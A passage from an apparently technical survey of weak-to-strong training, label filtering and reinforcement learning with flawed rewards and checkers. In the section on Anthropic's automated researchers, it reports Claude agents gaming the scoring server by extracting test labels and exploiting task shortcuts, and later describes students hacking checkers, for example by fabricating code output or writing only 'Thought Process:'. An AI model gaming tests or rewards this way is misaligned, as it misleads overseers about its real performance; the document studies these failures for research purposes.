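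These gains are small, and Lu and Liu chose the best weighting separately for each type of test, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. The method also needs correct targets for all the training text, which are available in pretraining but usually not in weak-to-strong fine-tuning. A developer with some spare trusted labels could still test whether mixing them into training offsets part of the supervisor's bias.

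#### The active bottleneck

In September 2026, Zeinalpour and Najafi proved a theorem showing how limiting the number of labels can filter out a supervisor's errors, even when the student trains to convergence without regularization. They first considered a supervisor and a student that are identical linear models with p features. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, then labels m new examples for the student. Both models choose the smallest weights that fit their labels, as in benign overfitting.

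If m is at least p, the student copies the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, the student can learn only the part of the supervisor's weights that its m examples reveal, and it learns more about features that vary a lot between examples. The supervisor's weights on these features tend to be more accurate, so the student can lose a larger share of the supervisor's error than of its signal. If all features varied equally, the student would lose the same share of both and gain nothing.

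In simulations with 400 features, the variance of the features fell off as a power of their rank. The supervisor trained on 200 examples.

| How quickly the variance falls | Label noise | Numbers of weak labels with which the student beat the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (power of 1.8) | 0.5 | more than about 17 |
| Slowly (power of 1.8) | 2 | all numbers tested |
| Quickly (power of 2.2) | 0.5 | more than about 38 |
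| Quickly (power of 2.2) | 2 | 1 or 2, and more than about 29 |

In every case the advantage shrank toward zero as the number of labels approached 400. With too many labels, the student here becomes a copy of its supervisor but does no worse than it. Zeinalpour and Najafi also proved that when the variance falls slowly, the student has an advantage at every label count that grows in proportion to p and stays below it, so the useful range can be very wide.

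In the next setup, the student has more features than its supervisor, and the supervisor's errors come from having too few features, not from noisy labels. The number of labels or the number of the student's own features, whichever is smaller, now limits what the student copies.

Let w be the number of student features divided by p, the number of input dimensions. Let θ be the share of those dimensions that matter for the task, and let L measure the supervisor's shortage of features. If the labels are the bottleneck, the student beats its supervisor only when m/p lies between

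(s − √(s² − 16θw)) / 4 and (s + √(s² − 16θw)) / 4, where s = w + 3θ − L

If the student's features are the bottleneck, it beats its supervisor when w − θ is greater than L and

m/p > 2w(w − θ) / (w − θ − L)

One of their simulations used 400 dimensions, of which 20 mattered, and a supervisor with 16 features. This gives θ = 0.05 and L = 0.01. The formulas predict the following ranges for two students:

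| Student's features | Numbers of labels with which the student beats its supervisor |
|---|---|
| 320 | about 45 to 143, and more than about 650 |
| 800 | about 41 to 387 |

For the student with 320 features, the gap between 143 and 650 labels contains the interpolation threshold, where the number of labels equals the number of features. Well above this threshold, more labels only help, because the student has too few features to copy its supervisor exactly. The student with 800 features has a wider useful range, but it has enough features to copy its supervisor exactly and does so from 400 labels onward.

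The number of labels also affects which sizes work. With 200 labels, the formulas predict that students with about 25 to 95 features, or more than about 430, will outperform the supervisor, while every size in between will do worse. The simulations agreed closely with the theory except near the threshold, where results varied a lot from run to run.

These are linear models, and nobody knows how to count the relevant features of a large language model, so the exact ranges can't guide fine-tuning. But the theorem does show that neither "use more labels" nor "use a larger student" is a safe rule on its own, because changing one setting can change which values of the other work.

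### When a supervisor makes both kinds of error

Most supervisors make both random and systematic errors, so more labels can help on some inputs and hurt on others. Suppose a supervisor compares pairs of answers. In 70% of the pairs, length is unrelated to quality, and the supervisor mislabels 20% of them at random. In the other 30%, the shorter answer is better, and the supervisor's bias toward long answers makes it wrong 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

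The student groups similar pairs together and gives the answer with the most votes, counting each weak label as one vote. Pretraining gives the student no votes on the ordinary pairs. On the pairs where the shorter answer is better, it gives a smaller student 6 votes for the correct answer and a larger one 12.

| Labels per group | Both students, ordinary pairs | Smaller student, short-answer pairs | Smaller student, overall | Larger student, short-answer pairs | Larger student, overall |
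|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| 5 | 94% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| 11 | 99% | 38% | 81% | 100% | 99% |
| 21 | 100% | 4% | 71% | 41% | 82% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

Of the label counts shown, 5 per group is best for the smaller student and 11 for the larger one. With 11 labels, the larger student is 18 points more accurate because its pretraining still outweighs the supervisor's bias, but with 101 the two students are equally accurate. A better pretrained student can be trained on a larger number of biased labels before its accuracy starts to fall.

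Even with 101 labels per group, both students are 8 points more accurate than their supervisor, because they average out its random errors. A developer who checked only whether the student beats its supervisor would conclude that training had gone well, even though the smaller student would have been 26 points more accurate with far fewer labels.

The bias is harmful here only because it makes most labels wrong on one kind of pair. A developer should therefore look for groups where the supervisor is wrong more often than right before collecting more labels.

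### What a pilot run can predict

A small grid of training runs can show whether a larger student or a smaller set of labels would help. A developer with 30,000 weak labels and three models from the same family could proceed as follows:

1. **Draw nested random subsets.** For example, use 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and all 30,000 labels, with each subset contained in the next. Together with three model sizes, this makes 12 runs, or 36 with three seeds each.
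2. **Choose a stopping point for each run.** With a fixed number of epochs, a student with more labels also trains for more steps, so the comparison would mix the effects of data and training time. Use trusted labels to compare each run at its best checkpoint.
3. **Test each model before fine-tuning.** This shows whether the weak labels improve on what the student could already do.
4. **Measure copied mistakes as well as accuracy.** Compare each student's agreement with the supervisor's right and wrong labels, as in the trusted-label test described earlier.

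If more labels raise the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers but not with its wrong ones, collecting more is probably worthwhile. If agreement with the wrong answers rises faster, the student is learning a bias, and a smaller subset of the labels may be better. If a student of one size does unusually badly just as it begins to fit all its training labels, it may be near the interpolation threshold. Using a larger model, using fewer labels or stopping training earlier could each help.

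The pilot is much less reliable outside the range it covers, so its largest run should use all the labels the developer plans to train on. In the example above, the two students have identical results with up to five labels per group. A developer who stopped there would see steady improvement and no sign that the smaller student would lose 15 points with more labels.

Extrapolating from one student size to another is also risky. PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess, so the developer should include at least one run at the intended size. If that takes too much compute, training a linear layer on the larger model's frozen features can give an initial indication with less.

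A pilot with one supervisor is also weak evidence about results with another. If people will provide the final labels, at least part of the pilot should use labels from the same people working under the same instructions.

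## Using the student's own behaviour to filter or correct labels

Training on a random subset of the weak labels discards right and wrong labels in the same proportion, but a developer would rather remove or correct only the wrong ones. Checking every label by hand would defeat the purpose of using a cheap supervisor, so most methods use a model's response to each label to identify the ones that are likely to be wrong.

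### The small-loss rule

If a network learns correct labels first, an example whose loss is still high early in training probably has a wrong label. The small-loss rule is to keep the examples with low loss and discard the rest. Tänzer and colleagues used it to build a simple detector for BERT:

1. Fine-tune the model for four epochs, so that it stops in the plateau before memorization.
2. Record the loss on every training example.
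3. Find the threshold that splits the losses into the two most compact groups, meaning that each loss is as close as possible to the average of its own group.
4. Treat the high-loss group as mislabeled.

On news text with shuffled labels, the detector's F1 was 94% when 10% of the labels were wrong and 98% when half were. F1 falls when the detector misses wrong labels or flags correct ones. But shuffled labels are the easiest case, because BERT could fit them only by memorizing them.

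Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, applied the rule during training instead. They trained two networks at once. In each batch, each network picked the examples on which its own loss was lowest, and the other network trained on those. The share of examples kept at epoch T was

1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the share of wrong labels. If 40% are wrong, the networks train on everything at the start, on 80% of each batch at epoch 5, and on 60% from epoch 10. A single network that accepted a wrong label would train on it, which would lower its loss and make the network accept it again. The second network is there to break that loop. On MNIST with half the labels wrong at random, co-teaching reached 91% accuracy, compared with 66% for ordinary training.

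#### What the rule keeps and discards

The rule works less well when some correct labels are hard to learn and some wrong ones are easy. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 pairs of answers, 80% of them correctly. Early in training, the student learns both the task and the supervisor's preference for long answers.

| Kind of pair | Number | Label | Student's probability for the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
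| Ordinary | 700 | right | 90% | 0.11 |
| Hard | 100 | right | 30% | 1.20 |
| Random slip | 100 | wrong | 10% | 2.30 |
| Longer answer is worse | 100 | wrong | 85% | 0.16 |

The developer discards the 200 pairs with the highest loss. This removes every random slip and raises label accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. But it also removes every hard pair and leaves all the biased labels, which now make up 12.5% of the training data instead of 10%.

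Both failures occur in practice. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested co-teaching on skin images, where 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image. Early in training, the method discarded every correctly labeled example of two rare classes, and accuracy on those classes was zero. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite failure and found that the mislabeled examples a model learns early are particularly harmful. These examples look more like the wrong class than their true one, so they pass the small-loss test. The paper proposes rechecking the early selection with the model from later in training. This probably wouldn't help with a preference for long answers, which the later model would have learned even more thoroughly.

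Trends in the student's predictions can help a filter keep some hard examples that are correctly labelled. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, observed that when a hard image has the correct label, the network's probability for that label usually rises faster than for any other class, even while it is still low. When the label is wrong, the probability for the true class tends to rise faster at first. Their method keeps an example if the gap between the probability of its label and that of every other class tends to widen. A biased label would also pass this test, because the student's predictions move toward it from the start.

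#### Results on language tasks

Evidence from language models trained on labels with realistic errors is mixed. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to recognize difficult sentences. They labeled every Wikipedia sentence as difficult and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, as simple, which made many labels wrong. In French, the small-loss rule left the AUC unchanged at 0.92, and co-teaching reduced it to 0.54, close to guessing.

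In English, the small-loss rule raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.83, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The unfiltered model had learned almost nothing, and a different filter raised the AUC to 0.92 while removing less than 1% of the sentences. So few sentences are unlikely to have caused the problem, and the unfiltered training run more likely failed for some other reason.

For preference data, a high loss may be weak evidence that the label is wrong. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that the examples with the highest loss made models worse, and tested whether wrong labels were the cause by reversing the labels of the 40% with the highest loss. The models did no better, so most of these examples were probably difficult rather than mislabelled. *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* (Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues,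 2025) reports that detectors designed for models like BERT don't carry over directly to models that generate text, because the two learn differently. Before deleting anything, a developer should have someone check a random sample of the flagged labels and another of the rest.

### Bringing back the hard questions

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured what filtering removes when one language model supervises another on math problems. They sampled ten answers per question from the supervisor and used the most common one as the label. If seven of the ten answers matched the label, the supervisor's confidence was 70%. They kept only the questions where this confidence was above a chosen threshold.

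Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but the remaining questions were easier and less varied. On MATH, a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the average rating fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the threshold rose. The share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the filter became stricter, the student's accuracy first improved, then declined.

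Their method therefore has two stages:

1. Train the student on the questions that the supervisor answers consistently.
2. Use this student to answer the discarded questions, also several times each. Keep the answers it gives consistently, add them to the first set, and train a fresh copy of the original student on both.

The table shows the PGR for two pairs of models. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

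| Supervisor and student | Task | All weak labels | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Deepseek 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Deepseek 7B and 67B | MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Most of the gain came from the first stage. The second added one or two points of accuracy on GSM8K and three to six correct answers out of 500 on MATH, which could be partly chance. The PGR also makes the Llama improvement on GSM8K look larger than it was, because the ceiling was only about 5.6 points above the supervisor. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%.

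Some students beat the ceiling, possibly because the weak labels were full solutions written by a language model, which may be easier for another model to learn from than the datasets' own solutions.

The filter in the second stage was essential. When Shi and colleagues added all the student's new answers without checking their consistency, accuracy on GSM8K fell at three of the four thresholds they tried and stayed the same at the fourth. The right threshold is hard to guess, and finding it takes trusted labels. In a third round with Deepseek, the best one was 100% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH.

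Filtering by consistency also misses mistakes that the supervisor makes every time. These wrong answers have a confidence of 100%, so they enter the training set in the first stage. If the student learns such a mistake, the student will make it consistently on the discarded questions too.

Balanced sampling is another way to keep variety. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of biological reasoning. They sorted the weak labels into four groups by whether several supervisors agreed on the step and whether they agreed on similar steps. They chose training examples so that each group supplied about a quarter of the steps, instead of keeping only the steps with full agreement.

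### Learning which labels to trust

A filter can catch systematic errors if it has learned from trusted labels where those errors occur. *Trust Functions* describes a filter that uses the supervisor's internal state instead of the student's loss. A small neural network takes the supervisor's last-layer representation of an answer's final token and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained this network on questions with known answers, marking each of the supervisor's answers right or wrong. They then used it to score the supervisor's answers to new questions and trained the student on the highest-scoring ones.

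The table gives test accuracy for some of their students. Within each row, every training set had the same number of examples.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
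| Math (AIME) | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Math (MATH) | Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The Llama result is the most encouraging for a developer worried about bad supervision. Random weak labels made the student worse than before training, while the trusted ones worked almost as well as correct labels. On AIME, filtering added only 0.6 points.

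On chess, the larger Qwen3 student did better with trusted weak labels than with correct ones. Of the labels the filter kept, 95% were correct, and the filter favored easier puzzles. Correcting the other 5% changed accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter chose. Random puzzles of the same difficulty did not help the largest students, so the advantage did not come from easier puzzles alone.

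The general-knowledge results may be too optimistic. The trust function was trained on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, then tested on five other question sets. On OpenBookQA and two parts of ARC, it separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. On SciQ and SocialIQA, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.85. Overlap is a likely explanation, since MMLU's large auxiliary training set includes questions taken from ARC and OpenBookQA. The trust function may have been trained on the correct answers to many of the questions it was scoring.

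#### How many trusted labels it takes

In a test on chess, the trust function's AUC rose steadily with the number of labeled puzzles used to train it:

| Labeled puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

These labels can come from another dataset, but only if the task has the same form. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, little better than guessing.

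The developer also needs trusted labels from the target task to decide how many weak labels to keep. Suppose n of these trusted examples score above a threshold, and the supervisor is wrong on a share r of them. With 95% confidence, the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

r + √(ln(20) / (2n))

With n = 1,000, the second term is 3.9 points, so to be confident that at most 10% of the kept labels are wrong, the developer must find at most 6.1% wrong in the sample. With n = 200, the limit is 1.3%. In the researchers' example, the chosen threshold kept only 16% of the weak labels, so the developer would need about 6,200 trusted examples to get 1,000 above it. Trying many thresholds also weakens the guarantee.

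A trust function can learn to recognize a bias only if its training labels include examples of that bias, so it can't learn to recognize one that appears only on questions nobody can check.

### An automated search for better methods

Anthropic's study of automated researchers tested far more of these methods than a human team could. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training on chat preferences, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier supervising the 4-billion-parameter one. The agents wrote code, trained models and shared results. They had no correct labels, but they could send a model's test predictions to a server, which returned the model's PGR.

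Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Three of the agents' simpler methods use doubtful labels in different ways instead of discarding them.

#### Start with the confident labels (PGR 0.68)

This method trains the student in two phases:

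1. Train for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident.
2. Continue from the same checkpoint for three epochs on all the examples, at half the learning rate.

The student first learns the task from labels that are more likely to be correct, and the smaller updates then limit how much the doubtful labels can change it. One of the human-tuned methods trained only on confident labels and had a PGR of at most 0.23. Training on the other half of the labels as well may explain much of the difference, although the agents also had many more attempts. The method does not protect against errors the supervisor makes confidently.

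#### Soften labels the student cannot learn (PGR 0.62)

The agents called this method "epiplexity".

1. Split the training data in half. Train a copy of the student on each half and use it to label the other, so that no copy labels an example it trained on.
2. Train another copy on these new labels. For each example, record how much the loss falls between the first and last time the copy sees it.
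3. Leave the labels unchanged for the 60% of examples with the largest drops. Move the rest toward 50%, most strongly where the loss fell least.
4. Train the final student on all the examples with the adjusted labels.

Suppose the new label gives answer A a probability of 90%. The method lowers this to about 88% for an example at the 30th percentile of loss drops, and to about 68% for one at the 10th percentile.

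The loss should fall most on examples that follow a pattern. Unlike the small-loss rule, this method can keep the label of a hard example that starts with a high loss, provided the student learns it. But if the student already gets an example right, its loss is low and can't fall much, so the method may soften some of the best labels. A systematic error that the student learns quickly would show a large drop in loss, so the method would leave the wrong label unchanged.

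#### Weigh the supervisor against the student (PGR 0.78)

The third method calculates how likely each answer is to be correct, given both models' opinions.

1. Ask the untrained student to compare each pair of answers, using several prompts and both orders. Its average preference is the starting estimate.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of examples. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree.
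3. Combine them with Bayes' rule to get a new label.
4. Train the student on the new labels, then use its improved predictions to repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this twice.

Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the new probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, it is 31%, so the label follows the student in the first case and the supervisor in the second.

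Without correct labels, the supervisor's reliability is hard to estimate, so the method infers it largely from how well the weak labels match the student's predictions. If both models prefer long answers, their agreement will make the supervisor look reliable on the pairs where it is biased. Like the confidence loss, this method depends on the student's predictions being good to begin with.

Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the labels that best fitted the patterns in the student's own features. Wrong labels caused by an easily learned bias would fit those patterns too, so the method's success suggests that the small Qwen model's mistakes were mostly hard for the student to predict. That may not be true of a human supervisor's mistakes.

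### How well the methods transferred

The researchers then tested two of the agents' best methods on math and coding tasks that the agents had not used in their search. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on math, but according to Anthropic it made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

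A trial on a larger model also failed to show a clear benefit. The researchers used the Bayesian relabeling method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on preferences about helpful answers, and the best version gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect their way of eliciting those preferences was too simple, since they tried only a one-token choice between A and B. They tested only one method, so others might still work at that scale.

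The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

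Luck alone probably can't explain most of the improvement. Suppose a test set has 2,000 pairs, the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart, and an agent submits 500 equally good models that are about 75% accurate. If their scores vary independently, the best will appear about 3 points too accurate, which adds about 0.15 to its PGR. That is far less than the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but more than the difference between some of the methods above. An agent that uses the scores to extract labels or guide further training could inflate its PGR much more.

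The agents also found shortcuts in the tasks. On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the student could ignore the supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but some shortcuts also worked on the separate, harder test sets meant to detect such problems.

### What to hold out

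A person who compares filters by hand can fall into the same trap more slowly, by trying thresholds and seeds until the test score improves. To avoid it, the developer should keep several things apart:

- **Trusted labels for building the filter.** These train a trust function, if there is one. The filter will look too good on examples it has learned from.
- **Trusted labels for making choices.** Use these to compare methods, thresholds, checkpoints and seeds. Include a student trained on a random subset of the same size, because using fewer labels can help even if the filter has no skill.
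- **Trusted labels for the final score.** Use these once, after every choice is fixed, and keep them out of reach of any automated search. Limiting the number of submissions is not enough. Wen and colleagues found that a limit stopped the agents' tricks only when it was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.
- **A dataset from another source.** A shortcut in how one dataset was built can also work on its held-out part. Fix the method before using the new dataset, and tune any settings on a separate portion of it.

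As with choosing a checkpoint, the labels used for scoring must be more reliable than the supervisor's. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), removing suspected errors from the training data did not improve a model that predicted which apps would be taken down. The examples dropped from training included difficult cases that the model needed, but the test labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels.

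## Preference training and reinforcement learning with faulty rewards

In most of the experiments so far, the student trained on a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own responses, and a numerical reward replaces the supervisor's labels. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so if the reward is too high for some kind of bad response, the student can produce that kind more and more often. The reward's error rate before training may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate later.

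Suppose a student attempts a hard problem many times. It solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts and writes something that fools the checker in 1%. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Many methods maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal result of such training is

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With β = 0.1, each accepted response becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected ones. The student ends up fooling the checker in 91% of attempts and solving the problem in 9%. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a 1% rate of wrong labels would usually do little harm.

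### Flipped preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of comparisons between answers, so the earlier results apply to it more directly. For a pair in which the label favors answer A over answer B, the loss is

−log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π is the student's probability for an answer, π₀ is the starting model's, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m measures how much training has favored A over B.

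Each label pushes its margin m up with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(m). Suppose the student has learned the task and gives the better answer a margin of 2. A correct label then pushes toward the better answer with a strength of 0.12. For a flipped label, the margin is −2, so it pushes toward the worse answer with a strength of 0.88. The wrong labels therefore have the largest gradients late in training, as in ordinary classification.

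*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a correction for labels that are flipped at random with a known probability ε:

[(1 − ε) × loss(A over B) − ε × loss(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, each label pushes with a strength of 1.33 − σ(m) instead of 1 − σ(m). If 20 of 100 similar pairs have flipped labels, the total push equals that of 100 correct labels with strength 1 − σ(m).

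The correction works only on average, because it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. The push from any one label never falls below 0.33, so long training may memorize flipped pairs even more strongly than before. Systematic errors are worse. If 80% of the labels are wrong on pairs where the shorter answer is better, and ε is still 0.2, the corrected loss treats the correct 20% as mistakes. On average, this has the same effect as training the student on a group where every label is wrong.

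*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested training on preference labels that were flipped with a probability that depended on the pair. As the flip rate rose, performance fell fastest with DPO and SimPO, a related method that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. Performance fell more slowly with methods designed for noisy labels, and the best of these learned which pairs were likely to be flipped. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also improved on DPO with noisy labels by penalizing overconfidence when the preference signal is weak.

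*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gave each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and learned the weights together with the student. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the student's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose. It was also higher than that of ordinary DPO on clean labels, so the weights probably did more than offset the flipped labels.

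Luo and colleagues also proved that one label per pair is enough to find every flip only if the margins are on the order of log n, where n is the number of pairs. This is because people sometimes prefer the worse answer, and the resulting labels look just like flips. With 10,000 pairs and a true margin of 5, there would be about 67 such labels. That number falls to about one only when the margin reaches 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. For closer pairs, a developer needs several labels per pair to find the flips reliably.

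### Reward models and distance from the start

A reward model learns from comparisons to score a single answer, and that score can then serve as the reward. If the comparisons come from a weak supervisor, the reward model will probably be quite flawed, since students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on ChatGPT preference data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a student trains against a flawed reward model. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones on its judgments. As a student learned to raise a smaller model's score, its true reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

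d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5. It falls to 1.35 at d = 8 and returns to its starting level of zero at d = 12.2.

This distance plays the same role as training time in the earlier sections. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the true reward peaked at step 1,000, the student would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

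A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the student closer to its starting model, but the true reward at any given distance from that model was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

A larger reward model had a lower b, which moves the peak outward and raises it. In the example, lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises it to 3.1. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A single pass over four times as many comparisons was much better than four passes over the original set, which were no better than one.

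Random error alone should not produce the decline. If the reward is the sum of the true value and independent noise, each normally distributed, selecting for a higher reward still raises the true value on average. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true value, an average of 80% of each gain in reward is a gain in true value. A falling true value therefore suggests errors that become larger or more common as the student moves away from its starting point. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths but not far beyond it.

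Later work found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. A length penalty did not prevent the decline in true reward and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and trained reward models from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They proposed a new scaling law for rewards learned from limited preference data, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

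### Checkers that make mistakes

Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can compare the student's answer with an answer key or run its code against tests. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The student usually writes several responses to each problem, and training makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

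A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that if these errors are random, the direction of learning depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If the checker accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of correct ones, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference between these averages, J, is 0.5. In their model, a student with a positive J eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If J is zero, the student learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

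Real training runs are finite, so slower learning can still mean lower final accuracy. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. The score was essentially the average share of tests passed. Without reversals, the model scored 0.890. The score fell by less than 1 point when they reversed up to 20% of groups, by 1.4 points at 25% and by 2.0 points at 30%, then much further at 40% and above. These averages are uncertain by a few points.

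Whole-group errors are unusually mild because they reverse the update without changing its size. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. Reversing individual responses did more damage, with a best score of 0.864 at a 10% error rate, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the student never trained consistently on the same mistake.

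#### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key always rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with keys taken from the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points lower with all keys wrong. With 50% wrong keys, several algorithms meant to handle noise did no better than the standard one.

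They also found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Training on the original sample gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

#### False positives and false negatives

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built checkers with specific faults and used them to train students to add and subtract decimals.

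| Checker's fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower progress, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Slower progress, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts numbers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
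| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

False negatives did less damage because the student was still rewarded only for correct answers. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

When the checker gave false positives, the effect on accuracy depended on what the student wrote along with the trigger. Responses that began with "Certainly" usually still contained sound arithmetic. The student used the word "python" by writing code it could not run and making up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

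The researchers repeated the test with many triggers, each three word pieces long. Among triggers that occurred mostly in wrong responses, those that were common at the start led to collapse, while rare ones tended to die out because correct responses earned more reward.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A checker that accepted close answers on only one side of the correct number made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it taught the student to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

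An accurate checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent the plateaus, but preventing the collapse took one at every second step. Even then, students usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Real checkers make different kinds of errors. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based math checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study, a student trained against a language-model judge learned to write little more than "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

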